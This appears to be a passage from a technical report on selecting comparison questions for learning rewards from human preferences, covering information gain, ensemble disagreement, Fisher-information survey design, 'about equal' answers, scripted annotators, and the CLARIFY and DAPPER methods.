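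Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They also said several times that they couldn't tell the options apart when volume removal had chosen the question, but almost never when information gain had. This difference was statistically significant for driving and tossing but not for the real robot.

At the end of the driving and tossing experiments, participants saw two new trajectories, each optimal under the weights that one of the methods had learned from their answers. On average, participants thought the trajectory based on information gain fitted their preferences better (p < 0.05). The researchers left the real robot out of this test because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long.

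The final comparison is probably the most useful result, since it measures whether the learner got people's preferences right and not just whether they found the questions pleasant. But it doesn't show why the method did better. Information-gain questions would teach the learner more even if people made equally many mistakes on both kinds, and the study couldn't count real people's mistakes because nobody knew their true weights. With 12 to 15 participants and three tasks that a handful of features could describe, the study is also weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

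The study didn't compare information gain with random questions either. The two led to similar numbers of mistakes in simulation, so people might not have noticed much difference in how easy the questions were to answer.

A participant's comment in an earlier experiment suggests a difficulty that neither rule addresses. Bıyık describes a study in which 15 people trained a Fetch robot with one demonstration and 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. One participant found the queries hard to interpret and wanted the display to indicate, for example, which trajectory avoided collisions better. Bıyık takes this as a sign that volume removal can produce extremely difficult queries. Larger differences between the clips might well have helped, but the participant was asking for an explanation of what to look at. In this report's terms, the queries lacked intuitiveness, which the formula for information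 gain does not represent.

In the formula, the person's uncertainty is only the choice model's prediction. The researchers fixed the model's settings in advance, scaled the features so that each varied by a similar amount, and assumed that everyone was equally reliable. Someone with poor eyesight and a professional robot designer would have received equally "easy" questions if they had given the same answers.

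### Disagreement between reward models

Christiano and colleagues couldn't track a probability for every candidate because their reward models were neural networks with far too many parameters, so they selected pairs by how much three networks disagreed. The networks' predictions should agree where the existing answers already determine which option is preferred, and differ elsewhere.

This rule avoids the worst failure of volume removal. If the two clips are identical, each network gives them the same score and predicts 50/50, so the networks don't disagree. In the plate example, disagreement also ranks a 95/5 question above a 60/40 one. A variant that averages the networks' predictions and picks the pair closest to 50/50 would not avoid this failure, because identical clips would again get the highest possible score.

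Even the better version ignores how confident the person is likely to be. Suppose two networks put the chance of answer A at 40% and 60% for one pair of clips, and at 79% and 99% for another. The predictions differ by 20 percentage points for both pairs, so the rule treats the pairs as equally good. But if the two networks are equally likely to be right, the information gain is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.09 bits for the second. Both networks put the chance of answer A close to 50% for the first pair, so the person's answer is weak evidence about which network is right. A rule based on disagreement therefore selects harder questions than necessary when the choice is between pairs like these.

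A more stubborn problem arises when the networks fit noise in the person's answers. For example, a person who doesn't care whether a simulated robot walks smoothly or with a bounce might pick at random in a handful of such comparisons. If each network learns from a slightly different sample of the answers, one may estimate that the person prefers smooth walking 80% of the time and another that they prefer it 20% of the time. The networks now disagree strongly about a question on which the person has no opinion, so the rule will select it again. Further answers should eventually bring both estimates close to 50%, but they take up the person's time and teach the learner little.

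Information gain wouldn't solve this problem if the software calculated it from the same two networks. The calculated gain from another such question would be 0.28 bits, because each network predicts an answer with fairly high confidence. Subtracting the person's uncertainty helps only if the models can represent that uncertainty accurately, which is much easier with four weights and a fixed choice model than with a large network trained on few comparisons.

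### What later rules kept

Work after 2019 kept most of Sadigh and colleagues' framework, including choosing one question at a time, and mainly changed the score that the software maximises. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) used information gain to choose questions after the person had demonstrated the task. The demonstrations supplied a rough belief, which the comparisons refined. The 2022 thesis extended information gain to most of its other kinds of query, including rankings from several people with different tastes. It still used volume removal for one kind, a chain of choices in which each new clip continues the one the person has just picked.

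Choosing one question at a time is harder to justify than it first seemed. The 2019 paper claimed that a learner that always asks the question with the highest information gain would do nearly as well as one that planned the whole sequence. The argument relied on diminishing returns, where a question is worth less if the learner has already asked others. The 2020 paper withdrew that claim. Diminishing returns hold for a fixed list of questions, but not when each question depends on the answers so far. For example, if a learner is nearly certain that its owner wants speed, a question about speed and safety would teach it little. A surprising answer can make the learner uncertain again, and the same question is then worth more than before.

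The older guarantee for volume removal still holds formally, but as the 2020 paper notes, it applies to the volume before rescaling and so has little bearing on how well the learner does. There is therefore no useful proof, for either volume removal or information gain, that asking the best-looking question each time leads to good results overall. The case for information gain rests on the experiments and on the fact that it avoids the failures above.

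Bıyık and colleagues noted that designers may sometimes want even easier questions, and suggested putting a weight on the person's uncertainty. In the table above, a weight of 2 would reduce the score of the 95/5 question from 0.71 to 0.43. The score of the choice between a much faster and a slightly safer clip would drop from 0.37 to −0.21, because an owner who wants safety would often hesitate over it. They did not specify how large the weight should be.

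## How close should the two options be?

Putting a weight on the person's uncertainty makes questions easier, but it doesn't determine how easy they should be. Survey statisticians have worked on a version of this problem for decades. They assume a choice model, calculate how precisely each possible question would let them estimate the model's weights, and look for the gap between the options that gives the most precise estimates. The best gap depends heavily on what the designer can change.

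### Fisher information

Their measure of precision is Fisher information. It compares how sharply the chances of each answer would shift if the unknown weight were slightly different with how much the answers vary at random. Suppose two options differ by $x$ on a single attribute, the person gives that attribute the weight $w$, and $\beta = 1$. The Bradley–Terry chance of picking the better option is then $p = 1/(1 + e^{-wx})$. A small change in $w$ changes $p$ at the rate $x\,p(1-p)$, and a single answer has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Fisher information is the squared rate divided by the variance:

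$$I = \frac{[x\,p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p)\,x^2$$

Fisher information from separate answers adds up, and the variance of the best estimate is roughly one divided by the total, so four times the information halves the typical error. Fisher information applies to one assumed set of weights, whereas information gain averages over everything the person might want.

Moving the options further apart increases one factor, $x^2$, but shrinks the other, $p(1-p)$, because it makes the answer more predictable.

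### One attribute, and any difference the designer likes

Say the plate robot's owner wants the arm to stay away from the wine glass, and each extra 10 cm of distance adds one unit of value. With $x$ measured in steps of 10 cm, the formula gives:

| Difference between the two reaches | Chance that the owner picks the more distant one | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 0 |
| 2 cm | 55% | 0.01 |
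| 10 cm | 73% | 0.20 |
| 24 cm | 92% | 0.44 |
| 40 cm | 98% | 0.28 |
| 60 cm | 99.8% | 0.09 |

When the two reaches differ by 2 cm, the owner's answer is close to a coin toss whether they care about the glass a little or a lot. When they differ by 60 cm, the owner picks the more distant reach either way. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) illustrates the second case with an online shop whose customers skip almost every product it recommends, so a skip reveals almost nothing about how much the customer dislikes the product.

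To find the peak exactly, write the gap in value as $u = wx$. The information is then $u^2 p(1-p)/w^2$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$u\,(2p - 1) = 2$$

which holds at $u \approx 2.4$ and $p \approx 0.917$. The best question is therefore one that the person gets "wrong" about one time in twelve.

Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues derived this figure in *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better* for transport surveys, where the standard advice was to look for difficult, marginal choices. They credit Gunn, who had argued against 50/50 questions in 1981. Even perfectly chosen questions each add limited precision. Nine of them give an estimate only about twice its standard error, and reducing the standard error to 10% of the weight would take about 230.

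The designer also has to guess the weight in advance, since the best difference depends on it. If the owner cares twice as much about the glass as the designer assumed, the 24 cm question gives 43% of the information that a well-matched one would. If the owner cares half as much, it gives 58%. Options that are too close are therefore somewhat safer than options that are too far apart, and Toner and colleagues similarly advise assuming larger weights than expected. A reliable person should also get closer options than an erratic one, because information peaks at a fixed value of $\beta$ times the gap in value. Someone with a $\beta$ of 4 needs a quarter of the gap that someone with a $\beta$ of 1 needs.

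The 92% figure does not apply directly to robots, which usually need to know how one attribute trades off against another. If everyone agrees that further from the glass is better, the weight in this example determines only how consistently the owner prefers the further option. A robot that considered only this distance would behave the same way at any positive weight.

### Two questions that both split 50/50

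With several attributes, each $x$ becomes a list of differences, and an answer is informative only about the combination of weights that the question puts to the test. Suppose the owner gives speed and safety a weight of 2 each. The table adds up the information over both attributes:

| Clip A compared with clip B | Chance of A | $p(1-p)$ | Sum of squared differences | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
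| 0.1 faster, 0.1 less safe | 50% | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 1 faster, 1 less safe | 50% | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 faster, 1 safer | 98% | 0.018 | 2 | 0.035 |

The last two questions involve differences of the same size, so their informativeness differs only through $p(1-p)$, which is 14 times larger for the even split. The trade-off question is also more useful because its answer gives evidence about whether speed matters more than safety, while an answer to the last question gives evidence only about the sum of the two weights.

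But the top row also splits 50/50, and it is worth a hundredth as much as the trade-off in the middle row. The clips in the top row are near-duplicates, while those in the middle row have large advantages that cancel out. Both questions are hard to answer, and volume removal scores them the same because it depends only on the forecast.

The formula puts no limit on how large the trade-off should be. As Toner and colleagues note, the smallest possible variance for a ratio of two weights is zero. If one option could be enormously faster and the other enormously safer, even a tiny imbalance would produce a clear favourite, and the learner could work out the exact exchange rate between speed and safety. This assumes that people weigh enormous differences as precisely as small ones.

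### Utility balance and what lies between 50% and 92%

Survey designers traditionally assumed that all weights were zero, which makes every question 50/50 on paper. *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* (Huber and Zwerina, 1996) showed that reasonable guesses at the weights lead to more efficient questionnaires, because designers can then match options of similar overall value, whose advantages roughly cancel. This is called utility balance. The finding doesn't really contradict the 92% result, because survey designers often work from a short list of levels for each attribute, say three prices and three journey times. The list largely fixes the size of the differences, leaving designers to choose only how to combine them.

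Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, proposed designs between these extremes. They look much like standard designs, except that the designer uses one attribute to adjust the probabilities of the answers. Price is a natural choice because it can usually be set to any amount. She aimed for D-optimality, which means making the region where all the weights together plausibly lie as small as possible.

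For two options and $K$ attributes, of which one is freely adjustable, the quantity to maximise works out as

$$u^2\,[p(1-p)]^K$$

An unpredictable answer improves the estimate of every weight, which explains the power of $K$, but a wide gap in value improves the estimate in only one direction. The best design therefore has the favourite chosen 92% of the time with one attribute, 82% with two, 77% with three, 74% with four and 67% with eight. Toner and colleagues get 92% for any number of attributes because they let all the attributes vary freely and maximise the precision of one weight at a time.

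These designs still depend on a guess at the weights. One remedy is to average over many plausible guesses, which loses some efficiency if the best guess was right but avoids a large loss if it was wrong. Another, which Kanninen proposed, is to re-estimate the weights as answers come in and redesign the remaining questions. A robot that updates its estimates after every answer does the same.

However, adapting questions to a person's earlier answers can bias the results. *The impact of utility balance and endogeneity in conjoint analysis* (2005) examined a widely used market research method that estimates how much each feature adds to a product's worth, then uses those estimates to choose a next question whose options seem about equally attractive. Formal models, simulations and real data suggested that the method overstates the importance of minor features relative to major ones. A robot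 trained this way might put too much weight on moving smoothly and too little on protecting the wine glass.

### Do efficient questions make people less consistent?

All of these results hold $\beta$ fixed while the questions change. If demanding questions lower $\beta$, part of the predicted gain disappears. With $\beta$ included, the information in an answer is $\beta^2 p(1-p)\,x^2$. For a 50/50 question, a 30% drop in $\beta$ therefore cuts the information roughly in half, which would cancel the gain from a questionnaire calculated to be twice as efficient with $\beta$ fixed.

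*Designing discrete choice experiments* (2008) tested for such a drop in 44 experiments on two kinds of product. The experimenters varied the number of attributes and how far apart their levels were. People answered less consistently as statistical efficiency rose, whatever the number of attributes. The effect remained statistically significant after the analysis allowed for differences in taste.

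*Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments* (Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues, 2016) reviews several related tests. In 2005, Viney, Savage and Louviere compared a utility-balanced questionnaire with a random one and an orthogonal one, in which the attributes vary independently of each other. All three gave the same underlying weights, but people answered the balanced one more randomly. Bliemer and Rose found in 2011 that efficient designs still gave more precise estimates than orthogonal ones. They suspected that people answered the efficient questions with more error, because orthogonal questionnaires contain more questions where one option is better in every way.

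#### The parking experiment

Toner and colleagues tested the 92% rule directly in the summer of 1996. Staff at the University of Leeds answered nine questions about parking, each a choice between two options that differed in the yearly cost of a permit, the time spent searching for a space and the walk to work. Of those who replied, 121 had an orthogonal questionnaire and 152 had one the researchers had optimised. In eight of the nine optimised questions, the favourite should have been chosen between 90% and 93% of the time. The researchers expected t-ratios (estimates divided by their standard errors) to be 48% to 106% higher than with the orthogonal version.

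The actual gains, corrected for the different group sizes, were 4% for cost, 24% for search time and 47% for walking time. For the money values of search and walking time, which are ratios of weights, the gains were 33% and 55%. The optimised questionnaire was better, but by much less than the theory predicted. Its fitted weights were 30% to 41% as large as those from the orthogonal version, and extra random error can have this effect in this kind of model. By those weights, respondents would have chosen the favourites in the eight questions about 74% of the time on average.

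This surprised the researchers, who had expected wider gaps to make the questions easier. They suggested that the unrounded numbers had put people off, or that some options were too extreme to take seriously. For example, one question offered a permit that was £98 a year cheaper and 19 minutes less walking a day, but 14 more minutes of searching.

Another possible explanation involves Shubatt and Yang's ratio, which is the gap in value divided by the sum of all the differences. Under the weights that the Leeds researchers assumed, the average gap was about twice as large in the optimised questionnaire, but the differences on individual attributes were 2.4 times as large. The average ratio was 0.38 in both versions. If the ratio determines how reliably people choose, the new questions were no easier than the old ones, and the fitted weights should have shrunk to about 42% of their former size.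 Two of the three weights shrank by close to that amount. But this is only one experiment, a different group of people answered each version, and the researchers' own explanations would also fit.

#### Shortcuts in an efficient questionnaire

Efficient questions may also change how people choose. In a survey about end-of-life care, 525 people each answered two sets of questions. The first set had eight questions, which used only the best and worst levels of each attribute and had the highest possible statistical efficiency for their type. Sixty per cent of respondents answered all eight based on a single attribute, and most of these chose the cheapest care plan every time. The second set was less efficient and required less trading off between attributes. In that set, a third of the single-attribute group, or 20% of all respondents, chose against their preferred attribute at least once.

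The researchers took this to mean that very efficient questions lead people to take shortcuts. However, someone who weighs every aspect of the plans might produce the same pattern. The price could outweigh everything else when one plan has the highest price and the other the lowest, but not when the prices are closer. The answers of the remaining two thirds are ambiguous too, since four more questions may not have been enough to make them give anything up. Whatever the cause, eight answers that all follow the price reveal little about which other aspects of care people value.

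Ribeiro and colleagues looked for this kind of regularity in surveys about carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizzas. They used 32 or 33 designs per topic, with about 50 Australians answering each, and checked whether some set of weights would predict all of a person's choices. This happened more often when the options within a question differed on more attributes. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for how often random answers would look perfectly predictable, but the differences between methods of constructing a questionnaire disappeared. People may choose more carefully when options differ a lot, or they may fall back on a simple rule, and either could make their choices perfectly predictable.

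### How extra errors move the best difficulty

Suppose people do worse on close calls than Bradley–Terry predicts. One way to express this is to raise the gap in value $g$ to a power $k$:

$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g^k}}$$

With $k = 1$ this is the usual formula. Raising $k$ to 2 leaves the probability of choosing the better option at 73% when the gap is 1, but lowers it from 55% to 51% when the gap is 0.2 and raises it from 88% to 98% when the gap is 2.

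If the size of the differences is fixed, the best share for the favourite rises from 50% at $k = 1$ to 77% at $k = 1.5$ and 82% at $k = 2$, approaching 92% as $k$ grows. For any $k$ above 1, a balanced question carries no information, because a slight change in the weights leaves the person guessing just as before. If the designer can choose the difference freely, the best share is 92% for every $k$. The case for 50/50 questions therefore depends on people staying exactly as sensitive on close calls as the logistic curve implies, while the case for 92% depends much less on that assumption.

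Under Bradley–Terry, making both clips' advantages ten times as large multiplies the information in the person's answer by a hundred. If reliability instead follows Shubatt and Yang's ratio, the same change adds no information, because the ratio stays the same. But reliability can't depend on the ratio alone, since people would then judge a difference of a millimetre as well as one of a metre. A sensible designer would make trade-offs large enough to see clearly and expect little benefit from making them larger.

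Careless slips have the opposite effect. If 10% of answers are random no matter how obvious the question is, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the best gap for a single attribute falls from 2.4 to about 2.0, and the favourite should win 84% of the time. Very easy questions become less useful because a surprising answer may just be a slip. A designer would therefore want to know how often people contradict themselves on both easy and hard questions before choosing a target.

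### Experimental design for language models and robots

Researchers have recently begun using these methods in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on a reward model learned from people's choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why the methods apply. A language model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers. If the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, fitting the reward model to people's choices is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' numbers, the same calculation as in a parking survey.

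The lists are much longer, though. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries. Putting $K = 4096$ into the formula for D-optimal questions gives a best share of 51%. This figure is only a hint, because nobody can adjust one of these entries freely the way a survey designer adjusts a price. But it suggests that a designer who tries to learn everything in such a list at once will tend to choose questions with almost even odds.

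*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) applies experimental design to whole trajectories. Earlier work, including several papers from 2024, mostly applied it to a fixed list of options, where the optimisation is easier. A robot can't select a trajectory directly, because it has to find a policy, or way of behaving, that produces it. The paper's basic algorithm fits the weights to the answers so far, draws a random set of weights from those still plausible, trains a policy for that set, and compares a trajectory from that policy with one from the previous policy. An improved version collects pairs in batches and uses experimental design to select the informative ones.

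Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a Bradley–Terry choice model with a fixed reliability, so the model doesn't account for how hard a question is for the person answering. Their running measure of what the learner knows also leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$. It adds up the differences between trajectories and covers the unpredictability of the answers with a single worst-case constant, $\kappa$, because this takes less computation to update. The constant is the largest possible value of $1/[p(1-p)]$, so it is 4 if all questions are 50/50 and about 400 if the gap in value can reach 6. Their guarantees therefore penalize lopsided questions, whose answers give little information, but add no penalty for a question that leaves the person torn between two large advantages. They do try to reduce the workload of the people who answer, by asking fewer questions and letting people answer them in parallel.

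## What can a system learn from "about equal" and "cannot tell"?

Most choice models in this field assume that a person always picks one of the options. But people sometimes want to say that two clips are about equal, or that they can't tell, and many interfaces let them. These answers are harder to use than a plain choice because they may be evidence about what the person values, or only about what the person knew or was able to see.

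### A choice model with an indifference threshold

In some of their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues allowed a third answer, "about equal". They built on a model from 1977 in which people respond to a difference in value only if it is large enough. The smallest difference that counts is the threshold $\delta$. If $g = r_A - r_B$ is the gap in value and $\beta = 1$, then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - g}} \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + g}}$$

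and "about equal" takes the remaining probability. These formulas describe a person who forms a noisy impression of the gap and picks an option only if the impression favours it by more than $\delta$. At $\delta = 0$ nobody ever answers "about equal", and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With $\delta = 1$, the value Bıyık and colleagues used, it predicts:

| Gap in favour of A | Forced choice: A / B | With a third answer: A / about equal / B |
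|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 27% / 46% / 27% |
| 1 | 73% / 27% | 50% / 38% / 12% |
| 3 | 95% / 5% | 88% / 10% / 2% |

At a gap of 1, offering "about equal" as a third answer cuts wrong picks from 27% to 12% of all answers, and correct picks from 73% to 50%. The learner gets fewer picks, but 81% of them are correct instead of 73%. Whether this helps overall depends on how much the learner can get from the "about equal" answers.

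Simulated people made fewer wrong picks on all four tasks when they could answer "about equal", and the learner's estimates improved faster. To find out whether fewer mistakes explained the whole improvement, Bıyık and colleagues reran the simulations and ignored every "about equal" response. Using the responses gave better estimates on the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks, so the learner did get information from them there, but it made very little difference on the abstract system. Offering "about equal" also stops identical clips from being the best possible question for volume removal, but only narrowly, since with $\delta = 1$ they score 0.64 out of a possible 0.67.

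A designer doesn't know how large a difference a particular person needs to prefer one option. Bıyık and colleagues therefore gave each of 100 simulated people a random $\delta$ between 0 and 2. A learner that had to estimate $\delta$ along with the weights did worse than one that knew $\delta$, but better than one that forced people to choose.

The user study can't show whether real people answer as this formula predicts, because its participants had to pick a trajectory every time, even when they couldn't tell the options apart.

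### What a forced choice loses

In an example with invented numbers, the plate robot shows its owner a fast reach and a safer one. The learner assigns equal probability to three possibilities: the owner values the fast reach 3 units more, values the safer one 3 units more, or values them equally.

If the owner has to choose, the probability that they value the reaches equally stays at one third whichever reach they pick, because an indifferent owner would pick each reach half the time, which is also the learner's overall forecast. The learner could detect indifference only by asking again and noticing that the answers split. If the owner can also answer "about equal", the probability of indifference rises to 70% when they give that answer and falls to 23% when they pick a reach. Allowing this answer increases the expected information gain from 0.48 to 0.63 bits.

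Indifference is especially useful for learning trade-offs. If the owner prefers a reach that is half a metre per second faster but 20 cm closer to the wine glass, the answer shows only that they value the extra speed more than the 20 cm. If they call the two reaches equally good, the answer gives an estimate of how much distance they would give up for the extra speed. The estimate is rough if the owner's $\delta$ is large, because they will call many unequal pairs equal.

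### Why the reason for not choosing matters

The threshold formula depends only on the difference in value between the two reaches, so it gives "about equal" the same 46% chance for two identical reaches as for a fast reach and a safe one that the owner values equally. The learner could use the answer about the fast and safe reaches to estimate how much speed the owner would trade for safety, but the answer about identical reaches would be the same whatever the owner wanted.

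"I can't see a difference" and "I don't know" call for different responses than "about equal" does, such as showing a larger difference, giving a better view or asking someone else. Recording all three answers under one code mixes evidence about the person's values with evidence about the question.

The usual training procedure makes this mistake harmful. Software commonly stores a choice of A as the label 1, a choice of B as 0 and a tie as 0.5. Each answer then changes the gap between the two scores in proportion to the difference between the label and the reward model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts a 95% chance that the person will pick A. If they do, the difference is 0.05 and the gap widens slightly. If they answer with a tie, the difference is 0.45, so the gap narrows by nine times as much. That is right if the person finds the options equal. If they meant that the clips didn't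 show what they needed to see, one such label cancels the effect of several good answers.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests for learning from human preferences, gives equally good clips the label 0.5 and discards pairs that a person calls incomparable. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) labels incomparable pairs 0.5, which trains the reward model to score the two clips equally. Discarding an incomparable pair avoids giving it a misleading label, but removing the hard cases can bias the remaining data.

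### Scripted annotators

Real people are too slow and expensive for experiments with thousands of queries, so researchers usually replace them with a script that reads the true reward from the simulator. The script in *B-Pref* can imitate several human weaknesses:

- it skips a pair if both clips earn less than a set amount;
- it answers "equal" if the clips' rewards differ by less than a set amount;
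- it picks the worse clip 10% of the time;
- it gives more weight to the end of a clip;
- it chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

Lee and colleagues tested wrong answers, skips and ties one at a time, with ten runs for each setting. Wrong answers often made the results much worse, but skips and ties did not. On a difficult task with a simulated four-legged robot, skips and ties led to better results than an annotator who always named the better clip. This may be because such an annotator picks a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and training then pushes apart two scores that should be close.

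As Lee and colleagues define it, the script skips pairs in which neither clip is any good, but in discussing the skip result they describe the script as skipping similar behaviours. Someone who watches two robots fall over might well want to skip the question, but they might also think one fall was worse. Later work has kept the rule. *RIME* (2024) repeats the definitions, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five weaknesses at once, with the limits for skips and ties scaled to each simulated user's average reward.

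These scripts never miss a difference or lack the knowledge to judge one. They also switch from "equal" to a confident answer at an exact point, while the threshold model predicts a gradual change. Doing well with such an annotator shows that a method can handle missing answers, but learning from people requires more than that.

### Learning from skips which pairs to avoid

A skipped query may teach the learner little about what the person values, but it can still help with choosing the next question. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, built a method on this idea. It selects pairs from a fixed collection of recordings and works as follows:

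1. A person answers a batch of randomly chosen queries and skips any pair that is too similar to compare.
2. A neural network learns to place each clip at a point in an abstract space, called an embedding. Training moves the two clips of a skipped pair together and the two clips of a clearly answered pair apart. It also pulls preferred clips towards one another and rejected clips towards one another, so that good and bad behaviour form separate clusters.
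3. The software works out how often people gave a clear answer at each distance in this space, and samples new pairs mainly from the distances where clear answers were common.
4. From this sample, it asks about the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. The new answers then update both the embedding and the reward models.

The sampling step favours clear pairs without excluding the rest. Suppose people gave clear answers to 30% of the pairs at short distances, 60% at medium distances and 90% at long distances, and each group contains a third of all pairs. CLARIFY's formula would then draw about 2% of its sample from the short distances, 17% from the medium and 81% from the long.

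Mu and colleagues tested this with a scripted annotator that skips a pair if the clips' total rewards differ too little. At the setting they used most, "too little" means less than half of what an average clip earns. With this annotator, the following shares of the queries were ambiguous:

| Method | Turning a dial | Hammering | Sweeping an object into place | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARIFY | 24% | 37% | 31% | 53% |
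| OPRL, which picks the pairs with the most disagreement | 68% | 87% | 74% | 84% |
| MR, a plain reward model | 53% | 50% | 63% | 64% |
| PT, a reward model with a different architecture | 56% | 51% | 68% | 62% |

On hammering, the annotator skipped nearly seven out of eight questions that OPRL selected. CLARIFY also produced the best average behaviour on all nine tasks at this setting, and on eight of the nine when the annotator skipped even more. Several of these leads, however, are smaller than the variation between runs. The annotator skipped so many questions that Mu and colleagues used better recordings for some tasks to keep the methods from failing.

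#### Picking only the clearest pairs

Ease is not all that matters, because CLARIFY did worse when Mu and colleagues had it ask only about pairs at the distance where clear answers are most common. The success rate fell from 78% to 61% on turning a dial and from 68% to 49% on sweeping. They suspect that the clearest pairs were too much alike, so the learner kept getting answers to nearly the same question. These pairs may also have set an obviously good clip against an obviously bad one, in which case the reward model could already predict the answer.

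CLARIFY's results don't settle whether the opposite mistake, asking mostly ambiguous questions, is better than not selecting questions by disagreement at all. In the main results for the dial task, OPRL succeeds 57% of the time and MR 14%, which would suggest that a few valuable answers can outweigh many skips. But another table in the paper gives MR 57% with the same number of queries and the same skip setting, so at least one of the MR figures must be wrong.

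#### The test with human labels

Mu and colleagues also compared CLARIFY and OPRL with human labels on the walking task. There were three runs for each method and 100 labels per run:

| Measure | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with a clear answer | 63% | 53% |
| Clear answers that agreed with the simulator's reward | 87% | 67% |
| Total reward earned by the trained walker | 421 | 266 |

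The difference in accuracy may matter more than the difference in skips. If the 100 labels include the skips, CLARIFY's questions produced about 55 correct answers and 8 wrong ones per run, while OPRL's produced about 36 correct and 18 wrong. CLARIFY's ten-point lead in the share of clear answers is weak evidence, because it comes from only three runs and the share varied by six to nine percentage points between runs.

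The researchers gave the labels themselves. They knew the tasks and, like Christiano and colleagues' contractors, applied a given standard rather than their own wishes. Their written instructions were to judge the 1.5-second clips by stability first, then speed or smoothness, then upright posture, all parts of the simulator's reward. The resulting walkers were also far from ideal. With the scripted annotator and twice as many queries, CLARIFY reached 796.

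In a separate check of the skip rule, the same labellers judged pairs with small, medium and large differences in reward. As the difference grew, they gave clear answers more often and were right more often. This supports the assumption that people struggle when the two rewards are similar, but it does not support the sharp cut-off or the particular threshold in the script.

CLARIFY leaves skipped pairs out of reward training, so it can't learn from them how much of one quality a person would trade for another. Its embedding also treats all skips alike, because skipping is the only alternative to choosing. If the plate robot's owner skips a choice between a fast reach and a safe one because they like both equally, training moves the two clips closer together in the embedding, as if they showed similar behaviour. The method then tends to avoid comparing fast reaches with safe ones, even when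 the comparison would reveal how the owner weighs speed against safety.

### Training robots to behave distinguishably

Selecting clear pairs works only if the available recordings contain some. A robot that learns by gradually adjusting one policy tends to produce recordings that look alike. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a new policy from scratch every time the reward model changes, and ask people to compare its behaviour with that of older policies.

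The method also trains a second network, the discriminator, on which pairs people could decide between and which they couldn't. A new policy earns reward for doing what people seem to want and for behaviour that the discriminator expects people to be able to tell apart from earlier policies' behaviour:

$$r = 0.4\,R_{\text{preference}} + 0.6\,R_{\text{discriminability}}$$

The robot therefore creates the easy questions itself. The discriminator is also supposed to help choose which older policy to show next to the new one, but its effect on that choice is negligible. Under the formula as written and the setting Kadokawa and colleagues chose, the most distinguishable older policy is at most 0.1% more likely to appear than the least distinguishable one. They report that a stronger preference for distinguishable policies reduced undecided answers but made learning less efficient, because the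 same easy comparisons came up too often. CLARIFY's test of the clearest pairs is consistent with this.

#### How people answered

To find out when people can decide, Kadokawa and colleagues showed five people the same 105 pairs of clips of a simulated four-legged robot, in random order. A reference video above each pair showed the ideal posture. The researchers told participants to consider both the height and tilt of the robot's body, and to choose the clip closer to this posture or answer "can't decide".

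The researchers measured how far each clip was from the ideal, and used the difference between the two distances to estimate how easy the pair should be to compare. Participants couldn't decide on about 60% of the pairs with the smallest differences, but could always decide when the difference was above 0.4. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difference, and always right above 0.3.

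These answers changed gradually, as the threshold model predicts. Even among the closest pairs, people made a choice about 40% of the time and were usually correct. A script that never chooses below a fixed cutoff leaves out these choices, along with the participants' occasional mistakes.

The measure of difficulty correctly distinguishes between options that look different and options that differ in value. If the ideal body height is 45 cm, a robot at 37 cm and one at 53 cm look different but are equally far from the ideal, so the measure predicts a hard choice. But participants had one "can't decide" button for both this case and two clips that looked the same. They were also judging resemblance to a video, so the study doesn't show what people do when they have no settled preference.

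#### What the simulations showed

The main experiments used a script that could not choose between clips below a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. On the posture task, DAPPER needed the fewest queries at every threshold. At 0.4, a version without the discriminability reward needed more than three times as many, and methods that compared clips from a single policy failed to learn the posture within 2,000 queries. Kadokawa and colleagues estimate that DAPPER needs about a tenth as many queries as earlier approaches, though it still needs hundreds.

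The script can fail to choose between two robots even when the difference is fairly large. For example, a robot at the ideal height of 45 cm and one at 61 cm, both with the correct tilt, differ by 0.28 on the researchers' scale. This is below the middle threshold of 0.3, so the script doesn't choose either one, though most people would probably notice that one robot stands 16 cm too high. Testing with such a script makes a method that avoids hard questions look more useful than it would be with people.

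Easier questions also can't explain all of the improvement. DAPPER still beat the single-policy baseline when the threshold was zero and the script could answer every question. Kadokawa and colleagues attribute this to the baseline being slow to produce different behaviour, which training each policy from scratch avoids. At thresholds well above the range they saw in people, DAPPER failed too, because it could no longer find enough pairs that the script would judge. They expect people to have more trouble choosing as the number of relevant features grows, and their tasks had at most six.

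In another test, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered the queries after viewing three still frames from each video. The model rarely chose "can't decide" on its own, so the researchers instructed it to do so unless a statistical test found a difference. Without that instruction, it would have given confident labels to pairs it couldn't judge. With it, the model left 24% of DAPPER's queries undecided and answered 85% of the rest correctly. For the baseline's queries, it left 47% undecided and answered 62% of the rest correctly.

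### Distinct skills and visible motion

Other methods try to make clips easy to compare without learning from skips. Before CLARIFY, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, had a simulated robot practise a range of distinct skills before anyone gave feedback. To score a pair of clips, their software estimates how well each underlying skill performs and how much the reward models disagree, scales both quantities to lie between 0 and 1, and computes

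$$(1 + \text{difference in performance}) \times (1 + \text{disagreement})$$

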